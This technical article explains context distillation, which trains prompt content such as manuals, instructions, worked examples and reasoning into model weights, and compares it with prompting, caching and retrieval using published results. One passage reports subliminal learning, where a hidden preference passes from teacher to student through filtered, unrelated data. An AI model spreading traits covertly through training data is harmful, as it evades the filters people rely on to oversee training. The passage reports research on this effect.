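# Moving Prompt Content into Model Weights: Methods, Generalisation, and Trade-offs Against Prompting and Retrieval

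## Prompts, retrieval and weights as places to keep what a model needs

A large language model writes one word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next word, picking one, and repeating with that word added to the text. What it can say depends on the text it starts from, called the prompt, and on its weights, the numbers set earlier by training. Instructions, examples and documents usually go into the prompt, but a developer can also train them into the weights so that the model can use them when they are not in the prompt. Researchers call this internalisation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), a paper on turning documents into small sets of weights, counts it as successful when the model behaves as though the text were still in its prompt.

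A company that makes commercial dishwashers might have a service manual of 50,000 tokens and want a model to answer its technicians' questions. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the manual would be roughly 125 pages long. Page 40 might give the inlet filter a life of 400 hours, while a note on page 112 halves every service interval where the water is hard.

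A general-purpose model will still answer without the manual. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes how such models are trained. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text, and each wrong prediction leads to a small change in its weights, which number from under a billion to trillions. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and to reason. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model is used, which is called inference. If the company's manual was never in the training text, the words "change the inlet filter every" will lead to a spread of plausible next tokens, such as "three", "six" and "month". The model will output one of them in a confident tone. The company needs "400" to be the likely next token, and there are several ways to achieve this.

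### The manual in the prompt

The simplest approach is to put all 125 pages in the prompt, followed by the technician's question. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for every current model, and the manual would fill a twentieth of that. With page 40 in the prompt, "400" becomes by far the most likely next token, although no weight has changed. This is in-context learning, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends. The manual therefore has to be included again with the next technician's question.

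Doing this a thousand times a day takes a lot of computation. For each token it reads, the model calculates vectors called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The software stores these in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model need not reread 50,000 tokens for every word of its reply. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that lengthening the prompt from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cut the peak throughput of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single high-end chip by a factor of 77.

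Model vendors reduce the problem with prompt caching. They keep a prompt's KV cache after the first request and reuse it for later requests that begin with exactly the same text, at between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal input price on current models. OpenAI's documentation explains that any change makes the stored state useless from that point on, so the company should put the manual first and the question last, and keep the date out of the opening line. Stored prompts also expire. OpenAI guarantees them for 30 minutes by default, or for 12 hours at a higher writing charge. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, which restart each time someone uses the entry. A busy help desk would therefore keep the manual cached all day, but a technician who asks one question a week would pay for a full reading every time.

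With caching, the model doesn't have to reread the text, but the full cache still takes up memory while the model answers, and the model still has to find one line in 125 pages. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which accuracy fell as prompts grew longer, sometimes because models overlooked material in the middle. The company would have to test how much accuracy a current model loses on a text that fills a twentieth of its context window.

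### Passages on demand

Most questions need only a page or two of the manual. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the company splits the manual into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search program finds the passages that fit it best and puts only those into the prompt. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory methods for language models, trace the name to a 2020 system that searched Wikipedia with a neural network. Later versions also use keyword search, alone or combined with neural search. Five passages of 500 tokens would total 2,500 tokens, a twentieth of the manual.

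RAG is still in-context learning with a shorter text, and it leaves the weights unchanged, but it can fail at retrieval. A search for "inlet filter" will find page 40. It may well miss page 112, which mentions hard water and service intervals but no filter, and a technician in a hard-water town would then be told 400 hours when the right interval is 200. Han and colleagues make the general point that closeness in meaning to a question is a poor way to find everything needed to answer it. Prompt caching also helps less here, since the passages differ from one question to the next and only the instructions before them repeat.

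### The manual in the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. The company would train the model on material made from the manual, adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, as in pretraining. In the most common method, context distillation, a copy of the model with the manual in its prompt produces answers, and the model without the manual learns to match them.

Changing all the weights of a large model for one manual would be wasteful, and the company would have to store a full copy of the result. Many developers train a LoRA adapter instead (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). A model consists largely of big tables of weights, and each table W turns a list of numbers x into another list, Wx. A LoRA adapter leaves W frozen and adds a correction:

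Wx + (α/r) · BAx

Here A and B are thin tables, r is their narrow dimension and α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At r = 16, A and B together hold 131,072, and training changes only those. The company can keep one adapter per dishwasher model, attach the right one when a question comes in and remove it afterwards.

The model then receives only the technician's question, which is a dozen tokens long. *RoDeL* (2026), a paper on context distillation, describes the standard arrangement, in which the model that produces the training answers has the document and the model with the adapter receives only the question. Researchers call answering with the text open-book and answering without it closed-book.

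### What else people put in prompts

Documents are one of several cases, and "only the question" means something different in each. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) sorts earlier research in a similar way, into work that trained in a fixed text, such as a set of principles or a persona, work that trained in the model's own reasoning, and work that targeted the knowledge in the training documents.

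Standing instructions tell the model how to behave whatever the question is. The dishwasher company might want replies of two sentences, in the technician's language, that never advise opening the heater housing. Such text usually sits in a system prompt, which the software adds before the user's message without displaying it. Claude's runs to thousands of tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons for removing this text: it slows replies, costs money and may expose sensitive instructions to users. Once the instructions are in the weights, the model behaves as desired by default.

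That works as long as the bare question makes clear what the user wants, which it often doesn't. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, an early paper on the method, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) gave a model the inputs of ten language tasks without the task descriptions. It scored 9.0 on a measure of overlap with the reference answers, against 43.4 with the descriptions, because the inputs alone didn't show whether to classify the text or do something else with it. Training on the instructions raised the bare-input score to 34.7. In another experiment, they left a short code in the prompt, such as a zero in brackets, and trained the model to link each code to a task. So "only the question" can include a label of a few characters that stands in for a page of instructions.

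Worked examples show the model a few inputs with their correct outputs, such as five past fault reports with the repair codes that a human assigned. After training on these examples, the prompt contains only the new fault report. It is less obvious in this case what has moved into the weights. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples seem to help mainly by showing the task and the format of the answer, and that examples with wrong answers can still improve results. A model trained on the five fault reports may learn what a repair code looks like but not much about faults.

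Explanations and reasoning steps both spell out why an answer is right, but a person writes an explanation into the prompt, while the model produces reasoning steps itself on the way to an answer. An explanation might be that a report gets code 31 because the pump ran dry. In its reasoning steps, the model might work out that the filter lasts 400 hours, but the water is hard and hard water halves the interval, so the answer is 200. When developers move reasoning steps into the weights, they remove the written steps as well as the prompt, and the model has to go straight from question to answer. Snell and colleagues did this with the addition of eight-digit numbers. Current models write out their reasoning by default, so the company can train the manual into the weights and still let the model reason in writing before it replies.

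Nobody knows in advance which part of a document a question will concern or what the user will want done with it. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of a chipmaker's annual report of almost 100,000 tokens. An analyst might ask for a figure, a calculation over several figures, or a poem based on the filing, and a closed-book model has to answer from its weights alone. It also has no manual in the prompt to show which machine "the inlet filter" belongs to, so either the question has to name the machine or the software has to attach the right adapter.

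Models can also write the text that later goes into their prompts. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had a model work through problems, note what it learned from each, and collect these notes, up to 16,384 tokens for mathematics. No one told it which of its solutions were right. On Frozen Lake, a small grid game where the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole, a 1.7-billion-weight model succeeded 6.3% of the time on its own and 31.4% of the time with the best set of notes in its prompt. For the dishwasher company, the equivalent would be lessons drawn from closed service calls. When the model gets "only the question", here a new problem, it has to apply the habits described in the notes without seeing them.

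### Savings, flexibility and generalisation

Training a text into a model's weights removes 50,000 tokens from each question's prompt, which reduces memory use and waiting time. However, the company has to pay for the training before the first question. The saving depends on what the company would otherwise have done, since prompt caching has made long prompts much cheaper and RAG never sends the whole manual.

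Content trained into the weights is also harder to update. Suppose an engineer changes the filter interval to 300 hours. If the manual is in the prompt, someone edits a line, and with RAG they also re-index a passage. A trained model needs new training, and until then it will go on answering 400. Han and colleagues rate memory outside the model as the strongest for tracing sources, controlling access and proving a deletion, and memory inside it as the weakest. An adapter helps only in part, because the company can detach the whole manual in a second but can't take out page 40 or hide one chapter from outside contractors. The training may also damage what the model could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the central obstacle to teaching models one thing after another. Putting the text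 back in the prompt as a precaution can also hurt performance. When Wang and colleagues did this with system prompts, game hints and problem-solving advice that models had internalised, the models did worse with the text than without it in 8 of 14 set-ups.

The remaining question is whether the knowledge generalises, that is, whether the model can use it in ways that training did not cover. A technician may ask how long the filter lasts, in words that appear nowhere in the manual. She may ask the reverse question of which part needs changing every 400 hours. Or she may say only that she works in a hard-water town and wants to know when to come back, which requires combining facts from pages 40 and 112. A model with the whole manual in its prompt has both pages available, but a closed-book model has to recall both facts from its weights, given a question that mentions neither.

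## Training a model to answer without its prompt

Context distillation trains a model to give the answers it would give with a document in its prompt, but without the document. For example, a model with pages 40 and 112 of the dishwasher manual in its prompt can work out the 200-hour interval for the technician in a hard-water town. Researchers call this model the teacher, and they train a copy without the manual, the student, to match its answers. Only the student's weights change. Nobody has to write or check example answers, because the two models initially differ only in whether the manual is in their prompt.

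The procedure has five steps:

1. The company fixes the text C, here the manual.
2. It collects inputs x, such as questions that technicians might ask.
3. For each x, the teacher reads C and x and writes an answer. At every token of the answer, the software records the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token.
4. The student reads x and the same answer, without C, and produces its own probabilities at the same places.
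5. A formula turns the mismatch into one number, the loss, and the software changes the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

The software repeats the last two steps over the whole set of inputs, usually several times. After that, the company no longer needs the teacher. If the student is a LoRA adapter on the frozen model, the teacher and student can share one set of base weights. The software attaches the adapter only for the student.

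### The loss, and one step with numbers

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave context distillation its name and wrote the loss as

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the text to internalise, and X is text that both models predict token by token. The original model is p₀, and p₀(X | C) is the probability it gives to X when C comes first. θ is the student's weights, and p_θ(X) is the probability the student gives to X without C. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. Training searches for the θ that makes L smallest.

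For a single next token, the divergence is

Σ p₀(v) · ln( p₀(v) / p_θ(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and p₀ has C in its prompt. The teacher's probability stands at the front of each term, so the student pays most for underrating tokens that the teacher considers likely. This version is the forward KL. The full loss adds up the divergences at all the positions that count. In the 2021 formula that means every token of X, while in the question-and-answer form *RoDeL* averages over the tokens of the answers only.

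Suppose a document says that a certain code digit is 7. With the document in its prompt, the teacher gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the nine other digits, about 0.011 each. The student knows nothing about the code and gives every digit 0.1. The forward KL is then

0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 9 · 0.011 · ln(0.011 / 0.1) ≈ 1.98 − 0.22 ≈ 1.76

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

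A model computes a raw score for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities. For the forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For 7 that is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and for each other digit it is about +0.09. Training moves against the slope, so the score for 7 rises and the other nine fall a little. If training changed the scores directly, one step of size 1 would raise the student's probability for 7 from 0.10 to 0.21 and lower the loss from 1.76 to 1.09. More steps would bring the probability towards 0.9 but not past it, because the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Real training changes the weights that produce the scores, and those weights also affect the answers to other questions.

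The push on 7 doesn't weaken if the student initially gives 7 a very low probability. At a starting probability of 0.001, the slope would be −0.899, slightly steeper than before. This matters for documents because their most useful tokens are often ones to which a model initially gives very low probability. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) tested a larger version of the code example, using a 64-line document that only the teacher was given. Each line paired a key with a random code. With eight-digit codes and forward KL, the student's recall levelled off within 100 training steps. Reverse KL weights the mismatch by the student's probabilities, and Ye and colleagues use it on answers the student writes itself. With reverse KL, recall was still rising at step 400.

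A simpler method would train the student only on the digit the teacher happened to write. That digit would be 7 nine times in ten and wrong otherwise, so the student would need many samples to learn what it could learn at once from the full set of probabilities. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained on the full probabilities because earlier work had found that this injects knowledge better than predicting the next token, and they found the same in their own tests with LoRA adapters.

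### Why not train on the text itself?

The company could skip the teacher and fine-tune the model on the manual directly, as in pretraining. Askell and colleagues explain why this gives a different result from prompting. When the manual is in the prompt, the model predicts what comes after it, whereas fine-tuning on the manual makes the model more likely to produce text like the manual.

Their example is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't, because 64 appears nowhere in its training text and it has learned that such a text begins with 1. In their experiment, the fine-tuned models became very confident at counting once a sequence was under way, but they never started with 64, however long they were trained. Context distillation would train the student to start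 with 64, since the teacher has the list in its prompt and the student has to match the teacher's probabilities from the first token.

For the dishwasher company, the equivalent would be a model that writes convincing pages of a service manual. It may complete a sentence on page 40 correctly but still give a technician a vague answer, because the manual contains no questions from technicians. A single short text is also a tiny training set, and Askell and colleagues note that it is difficult to fine-tune on so little text without damaging the model's existing abilities.

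Distilling the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on it in the researchers' own test of assistant behaviour, but much of the advantage disappeared when they put two short example conversations before each test question. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned a good deal from the prompt but needed a cue to use it.

### The 2021 experiment

Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words long, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt was meant to turn a raw language model into an assistant, but it filled most of their models' 8,192-token context window, which was one reason to distil it.

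In practice they departed from the formula in a few ways. The teacher was always their largest model, with 52 billion weights, even when the student was smaller. Half the inputs were ordinary pretraining text and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, with room for about 1,500 tokens after the prompt. At each position they stored the teacher's probabilities for only the 50 most likely next tokens and combined the rest into one category, so the KL compared 51 categories instead of the full vocabulary of 65,536.

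The distilled models scored about as well as the prompted ones on many of their tests, though not all. For one test, the researchers wrote around 200 pairs of responses, and the model had to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one in each pair. In another, the models continued given sentences, and an automatic detector rated how toxic the continuations were. Prompting and distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts.

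Human raters who chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply preferred the prompted model to its distilled version about 53% of the time. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation lost something. The raters preferred the full prompt of fourteen conversations to a prompt with just one by a similar margin, so by this measure distilling all fourteen worked about as well as prompting with one. But the raters were not very sensitive judges, since they hardly distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the 52-billion one.

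### Fixed prompts and invented inputs

General web text was a reasonable input for a prompt that sets a tone, because the tone should show everywhere. Other prompts only matter for certain inputs, and often nobody has collected those inputs. Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022) worked on this case in *Prompt Injection*. That phrase now usually means an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, and the paper came out a year later as *Fixed Input Parameterization for Efficient Prompting*. Their prompts were fixed descriptions that a model would otherwise read before every request: a persona for a chatbot, the layout of a database, or the instructions for a task.

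They first trained a second model, the input generator, on prompts for which they had inputs. For databases, it learned to write questions a user might ask given a layout. They then gave it a new layout, had it write questions, and used these for distillation, with the layout only in the teacher's prompt. For comparison, they also trained the model on the text of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their tests, in this order: writing database queries, identifying what a pronoun refers to, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the sensible continuation of a sentence.

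| | Database queries | Pronouns | Does it follow? | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt present | 57.9 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| No prompt, no training | 14.5 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 60.0 |
| Trained on the prompt's text | 16.9 | 54.5 | 67.7 | 64.8 |
| Distilled with invented inputs | 36.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | 62.0 |

On database queries, training on the layout itself gained barely two points, while distillation closed about half of the gap to the model with the layout in its prompt. On pronouns, distillation closed nearly all of the gap. In the last two columns, distillation did worse than training on the prompt text. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the invented inputs, which were poor for tasks whose inputs have several parts or complicated sentences. These tasks also left less room for improvement, since the prompt itself added only four to seven points.

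The models were small, with 220 million weights for the database queries and 3 billion for the other three tests. Choi and colleagues also trained a Wikipedia article of more than 13,000 tokens into a model and estimated that it needed 280 times less computation per reply than a model that reads the article each time. Their evidence that the model had learned the article was a handful of conversations they had chosen themselves.

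### One question or many

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, write the loss with the inputs made explicit, as an average over x:

average over x of D_KL( p₀(y | C, x) ‖ p_θ(y | x) )

Here y is the answer. This needs no outside data, since a model with C in its prompt can produce both the inputs and the answers. However, every new C needs its own training run.

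The loss needs to be averaged over many varied questions. If the company trains only on "How long does the inlet filter last?", to which the teacher answers "400 hours", the student can bring the loss almost to zero by linking that answer to that exact wording, or by answering "400 hours" to everything. Either way, its loss is about the same as that of a student that has learned page 40, and the question doesn't test anything on page 112. If the company adds a few hundred questions on drain pumps, error codes and water hardness, a student that always answers "400 hours" does badly on almost all of them. The more varied the questions, the harder it is to match the teacher without storing what the manual says.

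*Doc-to-LoRA* calls these two cases query-dependent and query-independent distillation, and reserves the word "internalisation" for the second. It reports results for both on 100 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, with scores scaled so that a model with the passage in its prompt scored 1. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the test question itself scored 0.988. When it was trained instead on generated questions, it scored 0.506 with 20 questions per passage, 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100.

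The 0.988 is only an upper limit for context distillation. Training on the test question requires the teacher to answer it first, with the passage in its prompt, so the user would already have the answer. The other three scores describe what a user would get with a modest amount of training. They were still rising at 100 questions, and *Doc-to-LoRA* expects hundreds or thousands to do much better. Cho and colleagues trained on 600 to 1,300 questions and answers per document.

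A fair test therefore keeps the test questions out of training. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) generates its training questions from the document alone, then tests the system on the original, unseen questions from two published benchmarks.

### What the inputs let through

At any input x, the loss measures only the difference that C makes to the answer. If the company asks for the capital of France, the teacher with the manual and the student without it give nearly the same probabilities, so the loss is close to zero and the student learns nothing about dishwashers. Training on a question about filters teaches the student what the manual says about them. If no question touches on hard water, training does not move the note on page 112 into the weights, even though the teacher had it in the prompt.

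The right training inputs depend on what the text is for. Broad everyday text suits a tone or a set of principles, and queries suit a database layout. To teach new knowledge from documents, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* uses the documents themselves. The teacher reads a document from the beginning, while the student reads only a later stretch and has to predict it as well as if it had seen what came before. The developer can also design inputs that let the student tell which instructions apply, as Snell and colleagues do with short codes that each stand for a page of task instructions.

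The rule that unrelated inputs teach nothing has one known exception. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a system prompt saying it loves a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any reply that mentioned the animal and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The researchers found that this happens because such a prompt acts much like a single fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and the student learns almost the same vector from the numbers. The preference didn't transfer when the vector alone could not make the model prefer the animal, as with raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

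The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappears when training changes all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and that it mostly needs the same system prompt in testing as in training. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the matching system prompt and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A liking for wolves is also much simpler than the hundreds of separate facts in a service manual, and it's hard to see how one vector could carry them all. If the training questions skip page 112, the student will probably keep answering that technicians in hard-water towns should come back after 400 hours.

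## Moving worked examples, explanations and reasoning steps into the weights

So far, the student has received the bare question and learned to match everything the teacher writes. Snell and colleagues turned each part of this arrangement into a choice for the developer. Their recipe has four parts:

- The input distribution is the source of raw inputs for the task, such as fault reports. They can be real, or a program or a language model can make them up.
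- The teacher template turns a raw input into the teacher's full prompt by adding instructions, examples or explanations.
- The student template turns the same input into a much shorter prompt.
- The answer extractor takes the teacher's whole output and keeps only the part that the student has to learn.

Training then minimises

average over x and y of −ln p_θ( f(y) | S(x) ), with y drawn from p₀( · | T(x) )

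where T and S are the teacher and student templates and f is the answer extractor. If T puts the manual in front of the question while S and f change nothing, this is the arrangement from the previous section. In practice, Snell and colleagues matched the teacher's probabilities token by token. To save memory, they drew 100 sample tokens from those probabilities at each position and used their frequencies.

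Whatever is in the teacher's prompt but not in the student's has to go into the weights, and so does any working that the extractor cuts from the answer. For the dishwasher company, the choices might look like this:

| What moves into the weights | Teacher's prompt | Student's prompt | What the student learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Task description and a new fault report | The fault report | The repair code |
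| Worked examples | Past reports with their codes, and a new report | The new report | The repair code |
| Explanations | Past reports, their codes and the reasons for them, and a new report | The same without the reasons | The repair code |
| Reasoning steps | A question and a request to work step by step | The question | The final answer only |

### Instructions and explanations

The first section's experiment on ten language tasks used this recipe, with a student template that added nothing to the input. The teacher's prompt held a task description, two correct examples and two incorrect ones. Snell and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model, which had 11 billion weights, to follow instructions. Training closed about three quarters of the gap between the student and the teacher, and the student needed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

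To test explanations, they gave the teacher and the student the same prompt, except that only the teacher's included explanations of why the example answers were right or wrong. Across the ten tasks, the improvement in the model's score from having explanations in the prompt had a correlation of 0.75 with the student's improvement from distilling them. Explanations that did little for the teacher generally did little for the student. With only ten tasks, five of them chosen because explanations helped the teacher most, the exact figure doesn't mean much. Still, the company should check that a prompt improves the answers before it pays to train the prompt in.

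A student can also pick up its teacher's mistakes. In another test, the teacher's prompt stated a changed fact and told the model to leave other facts alone. On reworded versions of the changed fact, the untrained model scored 34, the teacher 73 and the student 79. On neighbouring facts that should not have changed, the untrained model scored 80, the teacher 58 and the student 48. The prompt had made the teacher worse on those facts, and distillation trained the errors into the student's weights.

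### When the student follows the wrong cue

Snell and colleagues taught a student model short codes that stood for four classification tasks, then shuffled the codes and trained it again to see whether new instructions could overwrite old ones. The choice of inputs caused a failure in this experiment.

In the first version, each code appeared only with inputs from its own task. Suppose code 0 means "judge the sentiment" and always comes with film reviews, while code 1 means "is this about sport?" and always comes with news articles. The student can then ignore the codes and judge the sentiment of anything that looks like a film review. To detect this, the researchers also tested the student with the wrong code, which should make a student that follows the codes do the wrong task and score badly.

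With the right codes the student scored 68%, compared with 49% for the untrained model and 81% for the teacher. With the wrong codes it still scored 61%, so it was mostly relying on the type of input. The researchers then paired every code with inputs from all four tasks, so that only the code showed what the teacher would do. The student trained this way scored 70% with the right codes and 16% with the wrong ones. The fix was incomplete on one task, choosing titles for stories, where the student still scored 44% with the wrong code.

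The dishwasher company could easily make the same mistake. If it wants detailed answers for technicians and cautious ones for restaurant staff, it might put a label in front of each question. But if every technician question in the training set is about wiring and every staff question is about cleaning, the student may learn to give detailed wiring advice to anyone. The training set should contain the same questions under both labels.

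### Worked examples

Worked examples already include correct answers, so a developer could fine-tune the model on them directly, without a teacher. Snell and colleagues compared the two methods on SPIDER, a set of English questions about databases that a model must translate into the query language SQL. For each database, they used eight questions and their queries as examples and tested on the remaining questions. Every model also saw a description of the database. The table shows the percentage of queries that matched the reference.

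| | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt (the teacher) | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| No examples and no training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Distilled from the teacher | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

With eight examples, the distilled student almost matched its teacher and beat direct fine-tuning by nine points. The researchers reported fine-tuning's best result over 25 passes through the data, which gave it some advantage, but they listed only one learning rate for it.

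Fine-tuning on eight examples adjusts the weights to produce those eight queries, and the training doesn't show the model how to answer a ninth question. In distillation, the generalising happens before the student trains. The teacher reads the eight examples and applies what they have in common to new questions, and the model can generate as many of these as needed. The student learns from all those answers, but it can hardly do better than the teacher it copies. With the examples in its prompt, the 6.7-billion-weight teacher got only 28% of the queries right.

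One way around this limit is to give the teacher several prompts. Snell and colleagues tested this on four databases whose descriptions were so long that only four examples fitted in the model's context window. They built eight prompts, each with a different set of four drawn from eight examples, and trained the student on the teacher's average probabilities across them. The student, which kept four examples in its own prompt, improved from 14.2% to 16.2%. The gain is small, and each figure has a margin of error of almost a point, but it came from examples that couldn't all have fitted in one prompt.

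### Reasoning steps

When the teacher writes out its working, the answer extractor removes the steps so that the student learns to answer directly. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a very small model on 500 sums, of numbers up to eight digits long, with every step written out. This teacher reached 93% accuracy when it wrote out its steps. They then had it solve many new sums, deleted the steps, and trained a student to go straight from the sum to the answer. The student's accuracy without written steps rose from 0% to about 95%, and it used one-eighth as many tokens as the teacher.

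Other ways of using the same 500 sums did worse. A model that learned the written steps and then the bare answers reached 72%, and one that learned both at once reached 61%. Distillation had an advantage because the teacher could correctly answer as many new sums as the researchers wanted.

The result was much weaker in the 11-billion-weight model. Its accuracy on eight-digit sums without written steps rose from 1% to only 17%, although its teacher reached 97% by writing out the steps. Some of the skill carried over to simple word problems such as "A has 7 turkeys, B has 2, how many do they have altogether?", where accuracy rose from 17% to 30%. To protect the model's other abilities, the researchers mixed 65,536 ordinary instruction-following examples into the training, and its score on such tasks barely changed, from 57 to 58.

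Addition is also an unusually easy case, because a program can generate any number of practice sums that all use one procedure. Answering the technician's question about hard water takes two particular facts and a small calculation. A student trained only on final answers may learn "200 hours" for the filter without learning to halve the other intervals in the manual.

### Agents and new programming interfaces

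In 2026, researchers applied the same idea to agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps by running commands and reading the results. The record of an agent's earlier attempts is a very long worked example that includes its mistakes. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) had a model try each of 749 programming tasks several times. A typical record was more than 80,000 tokens long, and together the records totalled 61.7 million tokens, about 60 times what fits in a current context window.

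To avoid running the teacher through every task again, the researchers used old records. At each step of a record, they gave the teacher a summary of the whole record and had it choose the next action. They trained the student to make the same decision from only what had happened up to that step. Because they never carried out the teacher's choices, they didn't have to run the programs or tests again.

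The model solved 5.3% of the tasks on a single try without its records and 76.4% with them in the prompt. Distillation raised the score without records to 51.4%, while fine-tuning directly on the same records raised it to 8.0%. One likely reason is that the records contain many failed attempts, which fine-tuning teaches along with the good ones. Distillation recovered 31.8% of the gain from having the records in the prompt when it used one set of teacher decisions per recorded attempt, and 64.8% when it used 16 sets.

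Most of this gain is specific to the tasks in the records. On 494 programming tasks the model had never tried, the success rate rose from 4.6% to 8.8%. It rose by about the same amount on tasks from unfamiliar code projects, so the model also learned something general. But a company that distils its closed service calls should expect the largest improvement on faults like those it has already solved.

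Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, built a test collection for this kind of training, the Memory Consolidation Testbed. It covers five uses of a prompt: lessons from an agent's past attempts, documentation for new programming interfaces, personas, instructions to refuse questions about certain people or things, and corrected facts. Two numbers describe each result:

Consolidation rate = (trained model without the text − original model without it) / (original model with the text − original model without it)

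Retention rate = trained model's score on things that should not change / original model's score on them

A consolidation rate of 100% means that training recovered everything the text added. Snell and colleagues had the developer supply the inputs, but in Cortex the model usually writes the practice questions itself, working out from the text alone what users might ask. For agent tasks, the questions come from the training environment instead. Cortex also trains the student to match the teacher's internal states as well as its next-token probabilities.

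The programming tests used 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026, too recent for the models to know well. Each package had one text to learn, a description of 222 to 503 tokens, and ten problems that a program could check. When a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model learned all 15 packages together, two versions of Cortex reached consolidation rates of 66% and 74%, compared with 41% for the best of three other distillation methods. Both versions of Cortex had at least 98% retention.

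Learning many texts together can be harder than learning one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B recovered 91–93% when it learned one package at a time and 45–59% when it learned them all together. The larger GPT-OSS-120B dropped much less, from 82–85% to 73–80%. Length alone did not predict the difficulty. For the Qwen2.5 model, about 600 tokens of refusal instructions were harder to learn than 5,000 tokens of package documentation.

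The agent results depended heavily on the task. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the prompt contained a summary of lessons from earlier games. On new games, the trained Qwen2.5 model had consolidation rates of 128% and 133%, meaning it did better than the original model with the summary in its prompt. Its training material included successful recorded games, which contain more than the summary does. Retention was about 88%, so the training did some damage elsewhere.

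On τ²-Bench, which tests customer service for airlines and shops, the rates for GPT-OSS-20B were 38.5% and −92.3%. These rates make small changes look large, because the summary raised the model's success rate only from 60.3% to 64.7%. A change of four points in either direction is therefore about 90% on this scale. Even so, one version of Cortex left the model worse at the task than before training.

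### Many examples in the prompt or in the training set

Suppose the dishwasher company has 150 or 5,000 past fault reports with the correct repair codes. It can put them in the prompt or fine-tune on them, and researchers have disagreed about which works better. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to unequal comparisons. Some studies that favoured fine-tuning gave the two methods different numbers of examples or used models of different sizes. Some studies that favoured prompting ran fine-tuning for only one pass through the data.

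The researchers' own test compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same 1 to 1,024 strings from an invented grammar. The models then had to assign higher probabilities to new valid strings than to strings with a single error. Given enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models, with between 0.5 billion and 13 billion weights, learned this almost perfectly through fine-tuning. With the strings in the prompt, results varied widely between models, and only a few came close to fine-tuning. The best number of fine-tuning passes over the strings also varied, with a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models, so a single pass would have made fine-tuning look much worse. Fine-tuning had no advantage on altered versions of the grammar, where both methods handled only the version closest to the original.

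*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning and prompting with examples on 23 reasoning and language tasks, using Google's Gemma 2 models. It also tests a combination, in which the model sees a few examples in its prompt both during fine-tuning and afterwards. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

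| | 30 examples: 2B | 9B | 27B | About 150 examples: 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
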